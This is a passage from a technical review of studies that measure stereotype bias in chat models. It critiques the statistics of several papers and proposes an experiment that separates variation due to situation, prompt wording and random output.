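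The spread of scores hardly narrowed. If all of o3's scores lay between 0 and 1, a mean of 0.13 would limit the standard deviation to at most √(0.13 × 0.87), or 0.34. The estimated standard deviation is 0.57, so some scores must have been negative. The low mean therefore averages stereotypical results with reversed ones, although the published figures don't show whether these came from different topics or from different runs on the same topic.

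Apsel and Jones also tested associations unrelated to social groups. People rate "restore" and "cause" as neutral words, but "restore" tends to appear near pleasant words and "cause" near unpleasant ones. Reasoning did not significantly change these associations (p = 0.31). Reasoning therefore seems to affect stereotypes in particular, perhaps because developers train models to avoid them.

### Separating refusals from answers

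A score near zero can also mean that a model refused to answer or ignored the required format. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (Cohen and Kincaid, 2026) analyses every trial separately to tell these cases apart. Each trial shows one word and two pairings, such as "male + career" and "female + family", and the model must pick the pairing that contains the word's category. In half of the trials, the pairings go against the stereotype.

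The first stage estimates the probability of a usable answer. The second looks only at usable answers and estimates how much more often the model is right when the pairings fit the stereotype:

ΔP = P(correct | stereotypical pairings) − P(correct | reversed pairings)

Both stages allow some words to be harder than others. Cohen and Kincaid ran 160 trials for each model and topic.

| Model | ΔP, career and family | ΔP, science and arts |
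|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.6 points (2.6 to 17.3) | 2.0 points (0.3 to 5.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.7 points (0.2 to 4.9) | 0.2 points (−0.2 to 1.1) |
| GPT-5 | 0.4 points (−0.3 to 1.7) | 0.1 points (−0.3 to 0.7) |

The ranges are 95 percent credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals. Refusals do not explain the difference between Claude and GPT-5, because both kinds of pairing produced usable answers about equally often.

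GPT-5 gave usable answers in 93.8 percent of trials, but the statistical model's estimate is about 98 percent. The gap is probably not an error, because the higher figure seems to describe a typical word, and a few difficult words pull the average down. With the reported variation between words, 98.4 percent for a typical word corresponds to an average of roughly 93.5 percent. The ΔP values may likewise understate the average effect.

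Unlike word sorting, the test has a correct answer for every word, so a model can follow the rule perfectly and still prefer "Ben" for office words when it has a free choice. Cohen and Kincaid tested only gender and ran each test once, so their results don't cover intersectional groups or variation between runs.

### The same identities in different situations

Yanaka and colleagues built a Japanese question set, inter-JBBQ, to study combinations of identities in everyday situations. Each question describes two people and asks about them, for example which of two guests at a matchmaking event paid the higher fee. Each has an ambiguous version, where the correct choice is "unknown" because the text doesn't contain the answer, and a clear version, where an extra sentence gives it. Eight templates cover renting, the marriage market, research careers and social etiquette. Filling them with attributes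 such as gender, nationality and salary gave 1,400 pairs of questions.

GPT-4o correctly chose "unknown" for 99.9 percent of the ambiguous questions but answered only 57.9 percent of the clear ones correctly. The test is unlikely to detect bias in a model that avoids choosing a person. The largest instruction-trained version of Swallow, a Japanese model based on Llama, scored 85.3 percent on the ambiguous questions and 86.8 percent on the clear ones. Its accuracy on ambiguous questions ranged from 59.2 percent for the marriage market to 99.0 percent for etiquette.

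This version of Swallow did not give more biased answers when people were described with more attributes. On ambiguous questions about the marriage market, it chose "unknown" 45.7 percent of the time when the two people's descriptions contained one attribute and 73.9 percent of the time when they contained five.

Yanaka and colleagues conclude from individual answers that the bias linked to the same attributes varies with context. In questions about success at a matchmaking event, the Swallow models that chose a person chose the woman over the transgender person, whatever else the text said about the two people. In questions about a humanities doctorate, the 70-billion-parameter model without instruction training chose a woman over a man. It switched to the man when both were American, and back to the woman when both also earned five million yen.

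These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because one compares women with transgender people and the other compares women with men. Single answers can also change for trivial reasons. In the questions about a science doctorate, the plain pair "female" and "transgender person" appears twice in the published results, and three of the four Swallow models answered differently the second time. The order of the options and the phrase for "unknown" varied between questions, which may explain the changes. Random output does not, because the models ran at temperature zero. Yanaka and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few questions per combination for a statistical analysis.

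The prompt's instructions also affect accuracy. A prompt that warned against stereotypes raised the largest instruction-trained Swallow model's accuracy on ambiguous questions from 85.3 to 91.8 percent, but lowered it on clear ones from 86.8 to 75.5 percent.

### The same question twenty times

Researchers have to repeat identical prompts to measure how much a model's output varies at random. Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026) did this in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, using 448 English questions of the same ambiguous and clear kinds. Half the questions combined race with gender, and half combined race with social class. Six models each answered every question 20 times at a temperature of 1.

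The second column of the table shows the average share of runs that produced a model's most common answer to a question. The last column shows the number of ambiguous questions, out of 224, that received a stereotyped answer at least once.

| Model | Same answer | Correct answer | Ambiguous questions with a stereotyped answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.5% | 97.0% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.5% | 93.8% | 12 |
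| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 95.5% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.8% | 96.7% | 24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99.7% | 87.8% | 26 |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.4% | 55.3% | 224 |

Randomness in the output was a minor source of variation for every model except Llama 3. Gemma 3 was the most consistent model but gave more wrong answers than any other except Llama 3, because it tended to repeat the same mistake.

The last column depends on the number of runs. A model with a 3.4 percent chance of giving a stereotyped answer each time would have a 50 percent chance of doing so at least once in 20 runs. The result for Llama 3 also isn't evidence that the model favors stereotyped answers, since a model that picked options at random would produce almost the same count. The average numbers of stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers would be more informative.

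Boufaied and colleagues also report a bias score from a single run on a larger set of questions:

bias score = 2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers other than "unknown") − 1

For clear questions about race and gender, the bias score was between 0.94 and 0.99 in five of the six models, which the researchers interpret as a strong tendency towards stereotypes. But a model that answers every question correctly would score 1 if all the correct answers fit the stereotype, and 0 if half of them did. The models' overall accuracy was nearly the same as their accuracy on questions where the correct answer fits the stereotype, so such questions probably made up most of the set.

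The table may also contain an error. For race and gender, all six models have bias scores that match, to two decimal places, their accuracies on questions where the correct answer contradicts the stereotype. The two quantities measure different things, so a copying or coding mistake is likely. Neither column is safe to use until someone checks the released code.

### Telling three sources of spread apart

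A chat model's bias score can vary with the situation, the wording of the prompt, or randomness in the output. None of these studies measures all three separately.

| Study | Situations or words | Prompt wording | Random output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 4,096 descriptions in one sentence frame | Three review instructions | None (temperature zero) |
| Apsel and Jones | New names and word order in every run | One | 50 runs, mixed with the changes of name and order |
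| Cohen and Kincaid | 80 words per topic | One | One run |
| Yanaka and colleagues | Eight templates | Two sets of instructions | None for Swallow (temperature zero) |
| Boufaied and colleagues | 448 questions | One | 20 runs |

A small experiment can measure all three:

1. Write 20 situations that resemble the system's real use.
2. Phrase the request in four ways that mean the same.
3. Put each of four groups (for example African American and European American women and men) into every combination of situation and wording, and change nothing else.
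4. Send each prompt five times at the temperature that the product uses. This makes 20 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 1,600 requests.
5. Score each reply as 1 if it is stereotypical, −1 if it is the reverse and 0 if it is neutral, and count refusals separately.
6. For every situation, wording and run, compute the gap between two groups or the interaction contrast between all four.

Each gap is then a sum of several parts:

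gap = overall average + situation effect + wording effect + effect of that wording in that situation + random output

Suppose that many runs give these average gaps for three situations and two wordings. The numbers are invented.

| Situation | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job interview | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Flat viewing | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Doctor's waiting room | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
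| Average | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

The overall average is zero, but there is a large gap in job interviews and an equally large reversed gap in waiting rooms. The variance of the situation averages is 0.25 and that of the wording averages is 0.02. If runs within a cell have a variance of 0.30, the total variance is 0.57. From the overall standard deviation of √0.57, or about 0.75, a reader could not tell that the situation matters much more than the wording. With only five runs per cell, chance adds 0.30/5 = 0.06 to the variance of the cell averages, and the analyst has to subtract this before interpreting the differences between cells.

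The same numbers show where extra effort pays off. With 20 situations, four wordings and five runs, the standard error of the overall average is:

√(0.25/20 + 0.02/4 + 0.30/400) = 0.135

Increasing the runs from five to 100 lowers it only to 0.132 and requires 20 times as many replies. Doubling the number of situations instead lowers it to 0.108. As with CEAT's context samples, an analyst who treats every reply as independent evidence can get a tiny p-value without testing more situations.

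Setting the temperature to zero removes the random variation but can exaggerate a bias. If a model gives a stereotyped one-word answer with a probability of 51 percent and the opposite answer with 49 percent, it will give the stereotyped answer every time at temperature zero.

### Scoring what a chat model writes

Some researchers have tried applying CEAT to a chat model's output, using a second, open model to compute vectors from the generated text. Peng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Bias Assessment in AI-Generated Educational Content Using CEAT Framework*, did this with AI-written lessons for training tutors. GPT-4o extracted the words for groups and attributes from each lesson, three people made their own lists, and Peng and colleagues compared the CEAT scores from the two sets of lists.

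| Course | Score with human lists | Score with GPT-4o's lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.127 | −0.101 |
| 2 | 0.043 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 0.230 | 0.241 |
| 4 | −0.166 | −0.172 |

Peng and colleagues take the correlation of 0.993 as confirmation that the method is reliable. With four courses, however, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.70 to almost 1. The correlation also shows only that the two sets of lists give similar scores, and both could mismeasure the bias in a lesson in the same way.

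The method reports one score per course and no distribution. If a text mentions several groups, the method averages the scores of all pairs of groups. One lesson profiles students of six nationalities or ethnic backgrounds, which makes 15 pairs, so a strong stereotype about one group could disappear in the average. A short lesson also contains few sentences about each group for CEAT to sample.

In *Invisible Influences*, Arimanda, Mukund and colleagues (2026) asked five chat models to answer questions as various characters, such as a Black woman with a disability in corporate America, and scored five replies to each prompt. They report standard deviations from 0.013 to 0.109. But the paper defines a positive score as stereotypical in one place and anti-stereotypical in another, so the sign of a score doesn't show whether a reply was stereotypical.

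In both studies, the score mixes bias in the generated text with bias in the model used to embed it. If a lesson describes Li Wei as disciplined and Aisha Mohammed as creative, CEAT may link Li Wei with discipline because the lesson does, or because the embedding model already did. Swapping the two names throughout the text helps separate these explanations. An association from the lesson should change sign after the swap, while one from the embedding model should stay the same.
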